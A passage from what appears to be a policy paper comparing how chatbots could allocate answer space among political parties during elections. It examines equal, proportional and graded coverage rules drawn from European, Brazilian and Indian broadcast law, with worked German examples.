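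Italy's Law 28/2000, known as the *par condicio* (equal conditions) law, changes which parties are eligible during the campaign. From the calling of the election until parties file their lists, only parties with seats in either chamber of the outgoing national parliament or in the outgoing European Parliament have access. In the last month, the columnist Vincenzo Vita explains, equality is absolute and includes newcomers with no seats. Borrello (2025), in *La «par condicio» rivisitata*, describes the result as a mathematical division of time that regulators fix in advance.

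Italian lawyers have argued about which programmes must treat parties equally. The government told the constitutional court that the requirement applies to programmes of "political communication", where politicians put forward their opinions, and that news is a separate category. But on 8 September 2022 AGCOM, the communications regulator, ordered all news outlets to restore equal treatment of the parties in their bulletins for the end of the campaign. A chatbot's answers don't fit neatly into either category. A list of who is standing resembles political communication, and an account of yesterday's coalition talks is closer to news.

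### Whether equality reduces coverage

French editors had long complained that equal time made campaigns hard to cover, and the 2016 reform provides a rough test of that complaint. The *Rapport sur les campagnes électorales* (2018) from the CSA, the broadcasting regulator at the time, gives the hours of speaking time for candidates and their supporters. The totals here are sums of its figures for general television, news channels and radio.

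| Period | Speaking-time rule, 2012 | Speaking-time rule, 2017 | Hours, 2012 | Hours, 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle period | Equality | Equity | 266 | 422 | +59% |
| Official campaign, first round | Equality | Equality | 150 | 222 | +48% |
| Official campaign, second round | Equality | Equality | 301 | 299 | −1% |

The regulator's conclusion that the increase proved the reform had worked is doubtful, because coverage rose almost as fast in the official campaign (second row), where the rule had not changed. If coverage in the middle period had also grown by 48%, it would have reached 394 hours, leaving 28 hours that could be attributed to the reform. The flat coverage in the second round is weak evidence of a larger effect, because only two candidates remain by then. News channels account for most of the growth in both first-round periods, and France had gained another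 one, franceinfo, in 2016.

Requiring equality may do more to prevent particular formats than to reduce total hours. In August 2022 AGCOM (2022) reasoned that Italian electoral law does not assume a contest between two lists or coalitions, and that the equal-treatment rules have to reflect this. AGI's *L'AgCom boccia il duello in televisione tra Letta e Meloni* (2022) reported that the regulator had therefore rejected a television duel between the leaders of two leading parties. Sichera's *Brevi riflessioni sulla disciplina della par condicio* (2025) discusses the debates that did not take place before the 2024 European election after another notice from the regulator. Viewers lost a direct comparison that many would probably have found useful.

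In France in 2017, three channels put all eleven candidates in one debate during the equity period, when they were not required to invite everyone.

### The case for equal mention

Equal mention gives every party on the ballot the same space because they have all met the same legal conditions. Voters may choose any of them, and giving some parties more space than others in a sense starts making that choice for the voter.

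Equal mention also gives no advantage to incumbents. Emmanuel Macron, who won the French presidency in 2017, belonged to no established political tradition and had no earlier results to measure his support by. The CSA reports that broadcasters struggled to decide how much time was fair for him under equity. Its own assessment relied on polls and signs of momentum, such as the size of his rallies. Under equality, nobody would have had to make that judgement. BSW, as a new party, would have posed the same problem for equity in Germany.

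A developer also doesn't need polls or past results, or a view on which of them to trust. This is an advantage in countries with few reliable polls, and for local elections nearly everywhere. But the developer still needs a list of eligible parties, and under equal mention that list is decisive. In the German example, BSW gets a seventh of the answer if it is on the list and nothing if it isn't. The CSA similarly attributed the strain on equal time partly to the number of candidates who qualify to stand, and noted that stricter nomination rules had not reduced that number.

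### Splitting, fringe parties and long answers

If one of k parties splits into m eligible parties, their combined share rises from 1/k to m/(k+m−1). If one of seven parties split in two, its share would rise from 14.3% to 25%, while each of the others would fall to 12.5%. This is why it matters whether the CDU and CSU count as one party. Equal mention also penalises mergers, since two parties that merge receive one share instead of two.

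In a similar French case, the centrist UDI asked the CSA before the 2017 parliamentary elections to recognise it separately from Les Républicains, although the two parties backed joint candidates in most constituencies. The CSA agreed to consider each party individually. Because equity applied, the UDI could claim only as much airtime as its own support justified. Under equality, the alliance would have received two full shares.

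A large party is unlikely to split up to gain airtime or space in chatbot answers. Die Linke won 8.8% in 2025, and if it had split into equal halves, both would have fallen below the 5% threshold. Ballot access is another barrier. Officials in Saxony-Anhalt admitted only 12 of the 15 lists submitted, according to the Landeswahlleiterin Sachsen-Anhalt's *12 Parteien treten in Sachsen-Anhalt zur Wahl des 21. Deutschen Bundestages* (2025). These barriers do less to stop tiny parties from multiplying, because tiny parties have no seats to lose. A developer can partly address this by counting parties that sit together in parliament or run joint candidates as one.

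A more common complaint is that equality gives fringe candidates as much space as parties of government. In 2017, the five weakest of the eleven French candidates together won 4% of the vote but received 45% of the time in the official campaign, almost exactly the 5/11 expected under equal division. The CSA found this troubling and proposed shortening the equality period by a week.

Supporters of equality can reply that nobody knew the 4% figure beforehand, and that voters need more help with unfamiliar candidates than with ones who have been on television for years. The result suggests that equal time did little to make fringe candidates popular, though we don't know how they would have done with less. These arguments do little to justify equal mention in answers to a question such as "who might lead the next government?", because most of the 28 German parties are irrelevant to it. The objection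 to equal mention is weaker for "which parties are standing?", because every party on the ballot is a correct answer.

The most practical difficulty is length. At 40 words per party, an answer on the seven main German parties takes 280 words and one on all 28 takes 1,120. French broadcasters had this problem with far fewer names. During the 2017 parliamentary campaign, the CSA wanted at least four candidates to speak in any programme that covered a constituency, and broadcasters objected that a news report lasts about two minutes.

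A chatbot can adapt more than a television bulletin can. It can give all 28 names in roughly 100 words and then offer details on any of them, or ask which Land the user votes in. This works for lists of parties but not for questions like "What do the parties say about rent?", because 11 words per party are too few to explain a housing policy.

### Equal in each answer, or only on average

Equality has never required broadcasters to include everyone in each programme. When TF1 invited five of the eleven candidates to a debate in March 2017, Dupont-Aignan went to court and lost. The judge held that leaving him out of one programme did not in itself breach equity, and the CSA expected the channel to give absent candidates fair access elsewhere. The regulator's 2027 rules extend both equity and equality to large video creators and take the same approach. IREDIC's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026)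 explains that interviewing one candidate without immediately inviting the rivals should not lead to intervention, but regularly favouring one could.

Chatbots could aim for equality at either level. If vᵢ(a) is party i's share of answer a, the two versions are:

- within each answer: vᵢ(a) = 1/k for every answer a
- across answers: the average of vᵢ(a) over all answers = 1/k

Giving every party the same space within each answer guarantees equal space across answers, but the reverse is not true. A chatbot that told each user about a single party, chosen at random, would give all parties equal space on average across its answers, even though each answer covered only one.

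When an answer has no room for every party, random selection can give them equal space on average. Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C, and room for two. The possible answers, in order of mention, are AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. If software picks one of the six at random, each party has a 2/3 chance of appearing and a 1/3 chance of coming first. If the two parties in each answer get half the space each, every party's average share is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as the formula requires, even though each answer leaves one party out.

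If each answer names m of k parties and every party is named equally often, each party is missing from 1 − m/k of the answers. With three of the seven main German parties per answer, this share is 57%. Ten of the 35 possible selections would leave out both the CDU/CSU and the AfD, the two largest parties. If the chatbot drew three names at random from all 28 parties, about 41% of answers would include none of the main seven.

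Averages work better for broadcasting than for chatbots because many people follow the same station for weeks, and a candidate who is absent on Monday can appear on Thursday. A chatbot's answers go to different people, most of whom probably ask a given question once. Even if someone asked five times and got three of the seven parties at random each time, there would be a 39% chance that at least one party would never appear. Averaging is fair to the parties, but it still gives each voter a partial list.

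Random selection also conflicts with Fisher and colleagues' uniform neutrality, since two neighbours with the same ballot could get lists with no party in common. A chatbot can reduce the harm by saying how many parties it left out and that it chose the others at random, and by naming the missing ones if the user asks for more. Ordinary software should make the random draw, because language models told to choose at random tend to pick some options more often than others.

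### Who comes first

Counting the words a chatbot gives each party would not reveal that one party always comes last, which makes it less visible because some readers stop early. Electron Libre reports that French regulators acted on a similar problem in broadcasting in June 2026, when they gave Radio France formal notice because nearly 60% of the Rassemblement National's speaking time on France Inter had aired between midnight and 5:59 a.m.

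Any fixed order favours some parties over others. Alphabetical order would always put the AfD first among the main German parties. Ballots in each Land list parties by their votes there at the previous federal election, followed by new parties in alphabetical order. North Rhine-Westphalia's list therefore began with the SPD in 2025, and BSW was the last party list in all four of the northern Länder mentioned earlier. A chatbot that copied the ballot would at least follow a public rule, and its users would recognise the order in the polling booth. But it would also favour parties that did well at the previous election, an advantage that equal mention is supposed to remove.

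Shuffling the names for each answer gives each of seven parties a one-in-seven chance of every position. Rotation makes the split exact. With three parties, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each party in each place once. Either method makes answers slightly harder to compare, and a user who asks twice may wonder why the order has changed, so the chatbot should mention that the order is random. When there is room for every name, random order burdens the reader much less than random selection, because the list is still complete.

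## Proportional coverage: space according to support

Equal mention gives the FDP as much space as the CDU/CSU, which won more than six times as many votes. Proportional coverage gives each party space according to its support:

vᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

As before, vᵢ is party i's share of total visibility. Coverage is proportional when vᵢ = sᵢ, where sᵢ is the party's share of total support, so a party with a fifth of the support gets a fifth of the visibility. Support is hard to measure because the usual measures disagree.

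### Votes, seats, polls or candidates

A developer could measure support by votes at the last election, seats in parliament or current polls. The table shows how many words each German party would get in a 300-word answer under each measure. The votes and seats are from the Federal Returning Officer's final result. Infratest conducted the poll for the broadcaster ARD between 30 November and 2 December 2026, and the figures are from fuldainfo's *Infratest* (2026).

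| Party | By votes, February 2025 | By seats, February 2025 | By poll, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 86 | 99 | 60 |
| AfD | 62 | 72 | 81 |
| SPD | 49 | 57 | 39 |
| Greens | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| Die Linke | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| BSW | 15 | 0 | no separate figure |
| FDP | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| SSW | 0.5 | 0.5 | no separate figure |
| All others | 13 | 0 | 30, including BSW and SSW |

Allocating space by seats instead of votes moves 13.7% of it from parties without seats to parties with them. Shifts in opinion in the 21 months after the election move almost as much, about 13%, and also change the order of the parties, with the AfD now ahead of the CDU/CSU and the Greens ahead of the SPD.

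Allocating space by seats produces the strangest result. BSW gets no words for 2.5 million votes, while the SSW still gets half a word for about 76,000. The provisional seat calculation in the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundestagswahl 2025, Heft 2* (2025) allots one seat per roughly 68,100 votes. With the 9,529 additional votes it needed to enter the Bundestag, BSW would have won about 35 seats and received about 17 words. Seats are a sensible baseline for questions about parliament itself, such as which coalitions have a majority, but they are hard to defend for questions about an election.

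Even vote share is ambiguous in Germany, where voters cast both a party vote and a constituency vote. According to the Bundeswahlleiterin's tables, BSW won 4.98% of the party votes but only 0.6% of the constituency votes, probably because it put up few constituency candidates. Allocating space by constituency votes would give it two words instead of 15.

Another possible baseline is the number of candidates each party nominates, which is available for a new party before anyone has voted for it. But a party can raise this number by nominating more people. It is probably useful only for local elections with no polls and no comparable earlier result.

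Proportional coverage can also depend on where the user lives. The SSW stands only in Schleswig-Holstein, where it won about 4% of the vote. A chatbot with information that the user lives there could give the party 12 words.

For a user elsewhere in Germany, the formula gives the SSW half a word in a 300-word answer, so it can hold only as an average across answers. If a useful mention takes 15 words, the chatbot would name the SSW in about one answer in 30. A party needs 5% support to get 15 words in every answer. Formulas that guarantee smaller parties a minimum avoid these omissions but are not strictly proportional.

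### Spain's timed election news

Spain applies proportional coverage to campaign news on public radio and television. Article 66 of its electoral law requires public media to respect pluralism, equality, proportionality and neutrality during an election period. The Junta Electoral Central (2011), the national electoral board, issued an instruction with rules for applying these principles and amended it in 2015.

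Under the instruction, broadcasters must give each party time in campaign news in proportion to its results at the last equivalent election in the area where the station broadcasts. For a general election, this means the previous general election, and a regional station uses regional figures. The instruction does not specify whether "results" means votes or seats. It requires parties to appear from largest to smallest unless the broadcaster's plan provides otherwise.

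Broadcasters submit their coverage plans in advance, and parties can challenge them. On 30 April 2015, for example, the Junta Electoral Central (2015) took note of the plan from RTVE, the national public broadcaster, for the regional and local elections of 24 May, and opened it to complaints. Parties can also challenge a programme within 48 hours after it airs, and the board must rule within five days of the complaint.

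Journalists have long objected to the resulting *bloques electorales*, blocks of campaign news with a set length for each party. Because the lengths are set before editors know what happened that day, a large party that did nothing of interest still fills its time, and an important story about a small party has to fit into a few seconds. The objection also applies to a chatbot when someone asks what happened in the campaign this week, but it has little force when they ask which parties are standing, since that answer doesn't depend on the day's events.

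In 2011 parliament extended the requirements of proportionality and neutrality to private television. García Mahamut and Rallo Lombarte (2023) describe widespread protest in the media against parts of the board's instruction, and the legal scholar Santolaya Machetti counts the extension among "steps in the wrong direction". The board had tried to soften the extension by asking private channels only to give priority to past election results, citing freedom of expression and freedom of enterprise. Chatbot developers are also private companies, so a law requiring them to provide proportional coverage would probably meet the same resistance.

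### Making room for Podemos and Ciudadanos

Strict proportionality gave no coverage time to two parties that were changing Spanish politics by 2015, because neither had won any votes at the previous general election, in 2011. The left-wing Podemos did not yet exist then, and the liberal Ciudadanos did not stand.

The board responded with the category of "significant political group", which it had already used in a 2012 decision and wrote into the instruction in April 2015. A party without seats from the last equivalent election qualifies if it has since won at least 5% of the valid votes in another recent election in the broadcaster's area. A coalition qualifies only if one of its member parties meets this test on its own. The instruction does not name Podemos or Ciudadanos.

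Public broadcasters must include significant groups in their plans, but give them less coverage than parties that won seats. Parties with neither seats nor significant-group status get even less. But private television may give a party without seats as much coverage as one with seats, though not more.

The amendment got the new parties on air, but gave them low priority. Podemos and its allies won 20.7% of the vote in December 2015, and Ciudadanos won 13.9%. Read literally, the instruction required public broadcasters to give both of them less time than any party that had won a seat in 2011, however small. In Germany, the same wording would give BSW less time than the SSW at the next election.

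### What speaks for the rule

Unlike equal mention, which treats parties equally, proportional coverage by votes treats voters equally, in the sense that each vote adds the same amount of space whichever party receives it. Supporters can add that a party's size is useful information. Someone new to German politics who reads 86 words about the CDU/CSU and 13 about the FDP gets a roughly correct idea of which matters more.

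The rule is also easy to check. Official election results are public almost everywhere, so anyone can calculate a party's share of the vote and compare it with the share of space a chatbot gives that party. The developer doesn't have to judge whether a party is serious.

A party gains no extra space by splitting if space is allotted by votes or polls. If Die Linke had divided into equal halves before the 2025 election and kept all its voters, each half would get 13 words, and the two together would still get 26. Counting the CDU and CSU as one party or two doesn't change their combined space either. The same isn't true if space is allotted by seats, because neither half of Die Linke would have won any.

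The list of eligible parties also matters much less. Adding the 21 smallest German parties to the main seven takes only 4.5% of the answer away from those seven, compared with 75% under equal mention.

### Does it keep large parties large?

Critics fear the same cumulative effect that the French constitutional court saw in equity, with extra attention making established parties stronger still.

A simple model suggests that proportional coverage slows change more than it makes large parties larger. Suppose that 10% of voters choose among the parties in proportion to the space a chatbot gives them, and that the other 90% decide on other grounds. A party won 5% at the last election and now has 10% support among that other 90%. Its result will be:

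0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 5% = 9.5%

The old baseline lowers the party's result by half a percentage point. At the following election its baseline is 9.5%, and if nothing else changes it gets 9.95%, so most of the penalty disappears after one election. But half a point can be decisive near a threshold, as it was for BSW. In the model, readers also respond only to the amount of space each party gets. If real readers pay extra attention to whichever party comes first, Spain's largest-first order would give the leading party an additional advantage that could grow.

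Equal mention of seven parties would also change the result in this model, raising the same party to 10.4%, above its support among voters who ignore the chatbot. A defender of proportional coverage can reasonably say that every division of space affects the outcome, and that proportional coverage at least follows voters' earlier choices rather than the developer's own preference.

### Old results and missing parties

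Election results can be badly out of date by the end of a parliamentary term. A chatbot that divided 300 words according to the 2021 result during the 2025 German campaign would have given the AfD 31 words, half of what its 2025 result would justify. The FDP would have got 34 words instead of 13, and BSW would have got none.

Polls were a much better guide to the large parties' support than the 2021 result. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Sonntagsfrage Gesamtdeutschland 2024* collects Infratest's 15 polls from that year. The last of them, in December, missed the February result of the four largest parties by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the 2021 result. A baseline doesn't have to predict the next result, but if the rule is justified because it follows voters' choices, a choice they have since abandoned is a weak reason to give a party space.

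Polls can also measure a party's support before its first general election. BSW reached 9% in one of the 2024 polls, so a chatbot that relied on those polls would have had a figure for the party months before the vote.

Using polls would have been worse for Die Linke. Infratest gave it a separate figure in only six of the 15 polls, always 3%, but it then won 8.8%. Even its 2021 result of 4.9% would have been closer. Infratest counted it under "others" in the other nine polls, so a chatbot using one of those would have had no figure for a party that was about to win 64 seats.

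### Depending on pollsters

Using polls lets private companies influence who appears in an answer. The choice of company makes little difference for the large parties. In early December 2026, ARD reported that the AfD led the CDU/CSU by seven points, based on Infratest's figures, while *Forsa* (2026), a report on a rival institute's weekly poll, put the lead at five. Switching from Infratest's figures to Forsa's would move three words from the AfD to the CDU/CSU.

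The choice determines whether BSW has a figure at all. Infratest included the party under "others" in December, while the polling institute INSA had listed it at 3% in September, according to the *Sonntagsfrage* page of the polling site Wahlrecht.de. A 3% share would give BSW nine words.

Sampling error is also larger for small parties, relative to their support. Infratest interviewed 1,426 people. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points for the AfD at 27%, or a twelfth of its support. For the FDP at 3%, it would be about 0.9 points, or nearly a third. The FDP's space could therefore vary between six and 12 words without any real change in its support.

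A developer can reduce these problems by averaging several institutes' polls over a few weeks, publishing the formula and the dates, and using the last election result for any party the polls don't list. That fallback would have given Die Linke 15 words in late 2024, which is too few but better than none. It doesn't help new parties, and many countries have too few reliable polls to average. Official election results are probably the safer default for a chatbot used in dozens of countries, with polls added where several institutes publish regularly.

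### News coverage as a baseline

A developer could give each party space in proportion to its share of news coverage instead of its share of votes or poll support. Journalists tend to notice a new party quickly, and coverage reflects things that election results don't, such as a leader's resignation or a split over policy.

In *Political balance in the news*, Hopmann, Van Aelst and Legnante (2012) reviewed research on western democracies and found two meanings of balance. Coverage can follow norms set by politics, such as Spain's timed blocks, or journalists' own routines for deciding what is newsworthy. Broadcasters seem to follow the routines unless forced to do otherwise. Newspapers are sometimes unbalanced by both standards.

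The routines give governing politicians and parties extra attention, which researchers call the incumbency bonus. In *Incumbency bonus in election news coverage explained* (2011), Hopmann, de Vreese and Albæk studied 4,592 news stories from five Danish election campaigns and found that the more unevenly political power was distributed, the more visible the government was. One study found the bonus in Germany but not in the Netherlands. In *Politics in the news* (2009), Van Aelst and De Swert compared campaign and routine periods in Flanders and found a smaller bonus during campaigns. A baseline built from an ordinary month of news would therefore favour governing parties more than one built from campaign news.

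To see how much a bonus could matter, take an invented example in which German journalists mention the governing parties twice as often, relative to their votes, as the other parties. The CDU/CSU and SPD won 45% of the vote in 2025, so they would get 90 / (90 + 55), or 62%, of the coverage. Any chatbot that copied the journalists' proportions would reproduce the whole bonus.

More attention doesn't always help a government. Governing parties usually lose votes while in office, and some political scientists think news coverage is one of the causes. According to fuldainfo, 89% of Germans in the December poll were dissatisfied with the governing parties' work, so extra paragraphs about what the government has done might well lose it votes. The bonus still takes space from parties that voters may know less about.

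News coverage makes some sense as a baseline for questions about the news. If a user asks what happened in the campaign this week, the parties that made news should take up more of the answer. But news coverage is a poor standard for judging whether a chatbot is neutral, because models are trained on news articles and often search them before answering. A chatbot that repeated the imbalance in its sources would match the baseline and appear unbiased. At least one audit of chatbots compares its results with several baselines.

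## Graded coverage: more for larger parties, a minimum for smaller ones

Graded coverage, or coverage by electoral relevance, gives larger parties more visibility but gives smaller ones more than their proportional share, through either a guaranteed minimum or tiers. It falls between equal mention, which gives the SSW as much space as the CDU/CSU, and proportional coverage, which leaves the SSW half a word in a 300-word answer. Brazil, India, Germany and the UK all have rules that use some version of graded coverage.

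### An equal part and a part by support

Brazilian radio and television stations must carry free campaign broadcasts for 35 days before an election. Article 47 of the election law divides the airtime among parties and coalitions that have a candidate, with 10% shared equally and 90% in proportion to their seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

The equal part makes a real difference only to the smallest parties. A presidential block lasts 12 minutes 30 seconds, of which 75 seconds are divided equally. Seven candidates shared the time in 2022, so each got about 11 seconds from the equal part. That was about half the total for Felipe D'Avila of the small party Novo, who had 22 seconds according to BC Notícias, and about 8% for Soraya Thronicke of União Brasil, who had 2 minutes 10 seconds. Four other candidates got no time because they didn't meet the legal requirements.

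India divides a much larger part of its broadcast time equally. Recognised parties have had free time on the public broadcasters Doordarshan (television) and All India Radio since 1998, and the scheme has had a statutory basis since 2003, according to CEO Manipur's *FAQ Allotment of broadcast time to political parties*. Rediff (2014) reported that six national parties each received 45 minutes out of ten hours on the national channel for the 2014 general election. They divided the remaining five and a half hours according to their votes in 2009. The Election Commission used the same method in 2024 with votes from 2019, according to ETV Bharat. Independent candidates and parties without official recognition got no time.

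Both schemes fit one formula:

vᵢ = m/k + (1 − m)sᵢ

Here m is the fraction of coverage divided equally, and sᵢ is party i's share of the support for the k eligible parties. Brazil's m is 0.1, and India's is 0.45 for national parties (4.5 hours out of ten). Setting m to 0 gives proportional coverage, and 1 gives equal mention.

Rearranging the formula shows who benefits:

vᵢ − sᵢ = m(1/k − sᵢ)

Among k parties, a party gains if its support is below the average of 1/k and loses if its support is above it. With eight parties, that average is 12.5%.

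India fixes each party's base minutes rather than m. If each of k parties gets a base of b minutes out of a total of T, then m = kb/T, so the equal part grows with the number of parties. In 2024, 59 state parties shared 30 hours on regional stations, with a base of 25 minutes each, so m was about 0.82. The Election Commission of India can also change the base. It set 45 minutes for the Bihar state election (*ECI allots digital vouchers to National and State Parties for free broadcast/telecast*, 2025) and again for five state and territory elections in 2026.

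A chatbot developer could choose m in the same way. If a useful mention takes 15 words, eight parties in a 300-word answer need 120 words between them, so m = 0.4. All 28 German parties would need 420 words, which is more than the whole answer, so no value of m would be enough. The developer would have to write longer answers, shorten the list or mention most parties by name only.

### Germany's floor for parliamentary groups

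Under Section 5 of Germany's Parties Act (text from TU Dresden), a public authority that gives parties facilities or other public services should treat them all equally. It may give more to more important parties, as long as each party gets the minimum it needs for the purpose. Earlier election results are a main measure of importance. A party with enough members of the Bundestag to form a parliamentary group must get at least half as much as any other party.

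The minimum is tied to the largest party. To qualify, a group needs 5% of the Bundestag's members, or 32 of 630, so the CDU/CSU, AfD, SPD, Greens and Die Linke all qualify.

Applying the floor to a chatbot starts with the parties' vote shares. The Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025) puts the CDU/CSU's combined share at 28.5%. (The 28.6% used so far includes a rounding error.) Half of that is 14.25%. The AfD and SPD are already above this floor, but the Greens rise to it from 11.6% and Die Linke from 8.8%. The figures for the eight main parties, including the SSW, now add up to 103.6, so dividing each by 103.6 turns them back into shares. The CDU/CSU ends up with 27.5% of the answer, and the Greens and Die Linke with 13.8% each. In a 300-word answer, Die Linke gets 41 words instead of the 28 it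 would get in proportion to its votes.

The law sets no figure for BSW, the FDP or the SSW, so the calculation gives them words in proportion to their votes. The SSW gets less than half a word, which is surely below the minimum any party needs. A developer who borrowed the German rule would have to decide what that minimum is.

### Tiers, and why Britain gave up its list

A tier system sorts parties into classes and treats everyone in a class alike. If wᵢ is the weight of party i's class, then:

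vᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 3 to German parties with at least 15% of the vote, 2 to those with 5% to 15%, and 1 to the rest. The CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD then have a combined weight of 9, the Greens and Die Linke 4, and BSW, the FDP and the SSW 3. The total is 16, so each unit of weight is a sixteenth of the answer.

Until March 2017, Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, kept a list of "larger parties". Broadcasters had to give these parties "due weight", but only had to consider "appropriate coverage" for all others. In Ofcom (2017), the statement that abolished the list, the Scottish National Party gives an example of how the list could go wrong. At the 2016 Scottish Parliament election, the list included the Liberal Democrats but not the Scottish Greens, although the Greens won more of the regional vote and more seats.

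The Conservatives and Labour, both on the list, opposed the change most strongly. Labour wanted national broadcasters to always cover the two main parties, because their contest would decide who led the country. The Conservatives objected to giving a party with a few elected representatives the same status as one with 50 or 100. Ofcom agreed but thought this was an argument against the list, since broadcasters can reflect differences in support better without one. Global, a radio company, argued for keeping the list because newsrooms need to decide quickly.

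Ofcom's current rule, in *Section six* (2024), requires broadcasters to give due weight to parties and independent candidates, based on evidence of past electoral support, current support or both. The rule contains no list and no numbers. Broadcasters must also consider giving appropriate coverage to those with "significant views and perspectives", whatever their support. To help broadcasters, Ofcom publishes a yearly digest of election results and polls, but does not comment on what the figures imply.

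When Ofcom itself weighs the evidence, it trusts election results more than polls, looks back over at least two elections of the same type and gives less weight to older results. A developer could write the preference for results over polls as a formula:

sᵢ = w × (share at past elections) + (1 − w) × (share in current polls)

with w above one half. Ofcom doesn't specify a value for w, and it probably wouldn't welcome one.

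Britain also guarantees every candidate a minimum, regardless of support. After nominations close, a constituency report must list every candidate standing, in audio or on screen. A radio station that repeats a report during the day can give the full list once and then direct listeners to a website. Participation does depend on support. If a candidate takes part in an item about their constituency, the broadcaster must offer a place to candidates whose parties have significant past or current support. Chatbots could easily do something similar by naming every party on the ballot and explaining more about those with more support.

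### The rules side by side

The table shows each party's percentage share of an answer about the 2025 election. It covers the eight main parties, so an equal share is 12.5%, compared with 14.3% if there were seven. The vote-based shares are slightly higher than the parties' actual results because the table omits the 20 smallest parties. Both mixed columns measure support by votes, although Brazil uses seats.

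| Party | Equal | By votes | By seats | Mixed, m = 0.1 | Mixed, m = 0.45 | German floor | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 12.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 28.1 | 22.0 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| AfD | 12.5 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| SPD | 12.5 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Greens | 12.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Die Linke | 12.5 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
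| BSW | 12.5 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| FDP | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| SSW | 12.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 |

The choice of rule makes little difference to the Greens, because their support is close to the average and they get between 12.1% and 13.8% under every rule. For the CDU/CSU, the largest share is more than two and a half times the smallest. BSW can get no words or 37 words out of 300, depending on the rule.

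Brazil's m of 0.1 gives the SSW about four words, enough for little more than its name. India's 0.45 gives it 17, enough for a sentence. The German floor protects medium-sized parties that are already in parliament. It gives the Greens and Die Linke more space, taking a little of it from the three smallest parties.

### Four difficult cases

A rule that gives sensible shares in an ordinary election can still fail when a party splits or a new one appears. The next table shows the shares that all seven rules give in four cases, again in per cent of the answer. In the first, Die Linke's 64 members of parliament split evenly into two parties after the election, and the developer credits each with half the old party's votes. In the second, a new ninth party has 10% in the polls but did not stand in 2025. The third compares BSW's actual share with what it would get if it had just passed the threshold.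 The fourth is the SSW's share for a user in its home Land, Schleswig-Holstein, where any rule that uses votes counts those cast in that Land.

| Rule | Die Linke, before and after the split | New party at 10% in polls | BSW, below and above the threshold | SSW in Schleswig-Holstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.5 → 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.5 → 12.5 | 12.5 |
| By votes | 9.2 → 9.2 | 0 | 5.2 → 5.2 | about 4 |
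| By seats | 10.2 → 10.2 | 0 | 0 → 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixed, m = 0.1 | 9.5 → 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 → 5.9 | about 5 |
| Mixed, m = 0.45 | 10.7 → 15.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 → 8.5 | about 8 |
| German floor | 13.8 → 24.2 | no set figure | 4.8 → 12.6 | about 4 |
| Three tiers | 12.5 → 12.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 → 11.8 | 6.3 |

When a party splits under the mixed formula, it gains m times what it would gain under equal mention, because only the equal part of the formula rewards splitting. A small m therefore removes most of the incentive to split. The German floor is surprisingly vulnerable to splitting. If Die Linke split in half, each half would have exactly 32 seats, just enough to form a group, and could then claim half as much space as the CDU/CSU.

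Brazil blocks this manoeuvre for the seat-based part of airtime. Its law counts the seats each party won at the election and ignores later changes of party, so deputies who leave to found a new party bring no time with them. If two parties merge, the new party keeps the seats of both. Ignoring later changes protects voters' original choice, but a breakaway party that has taken half its parent's supporters must wait until the next election to benefit.

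**A new party surges.** Every rule based on the last election gives the new party either nothing or just its part of the equal share. At m = 0.45, that part is 5% of the answer, or 15 words, which is enough for a useful mention. If past results count for two-thirds of support and polls for one-third, the party's support is 3.3% and its share of the answer rises to 6.8%. The equal share is the better safeguard in countries with few polls, but it only works if the party is on the list of eligible parties. India's scheme would give an unrecognised party nothing, however popular it was.

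**A party falls just below a threshold.** Under rules based on votes, a party with 4.981% gets almost the same coverage as one with 5%. Under a rule based on seats, the difference is 17 words. The German floor makes the jump larger, from 14 words to 38, because BSW would have had enough seats for a parliamentary group. The tier system has the same problem because one of its boundaries is at 5%. Moving that boundary to 4% would help BSW and the FDP, but some party at a later election would then fall just short of 4%. A formula without steps avoids this problem.

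A user in Munich cannot vote for the SSW, which stands in only one region, but the mixed formula with m = 0.45 would still give it 5.7% of the answer there if the developer used a single national list. India uses separate lists, so national parties share the national channel and state parties have time on regional stations. Ofcom also considers evidence from each nation of the UK separately. In the consultation that Ofcom opened in November 2016, the Liberal Democrats argued that parties which don't seek to govern the whole country should not have parity in UK-wide broadcasts. It makes sense for a chatbot to use the user's location to decide which parties are eligible before applying the formula. If the location is unknown, the chatbot can mention that some parties stand only in certain regions.

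On these cases, the mixed formula does best overall, with votes as the main measure of support and m at about 0.4. It gives a party some advantage if it splits, but small changes in support don't cause large jumps in coverage, and every eligible party gets some space.

### Who chooses m

The main objection to graded coverage is that a developer can't derive m or the boundaries between tiers from the election result. Someone has to choose them, and the choice helps some parties and hurts others. Equal mention and proportional coverage at least rest on principles that people can state in a sentence.

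Brazil's history supports the worry. In 2012 the law divided two-thirds of airtime by seats and the other third equally. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADI 4.430 / DF* (2012) deals with a dispute over whether parties that had elected no deputies could share in the two-thirds. Congress has since raised the part divided by seats to 90%, which cuts the share of a party with no seats by 70%. Most of the members eligible to vote on the change probably belonged to parties that gained from it.

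However, m = 0 and m = 1 are also choices, and the most extreme ones. A developer can also justify a value between them without considering which parties benefit, by starting from the number of words a useful mention needs. Modest disagreements about m change the coverage only slightly. Raising m by 0.1 takes about five words out of 300 from the CDU/CSU and gives about four to the SSW. Tier boundaries are harder to defend, since a few thousand votes can nearly double a party's space.

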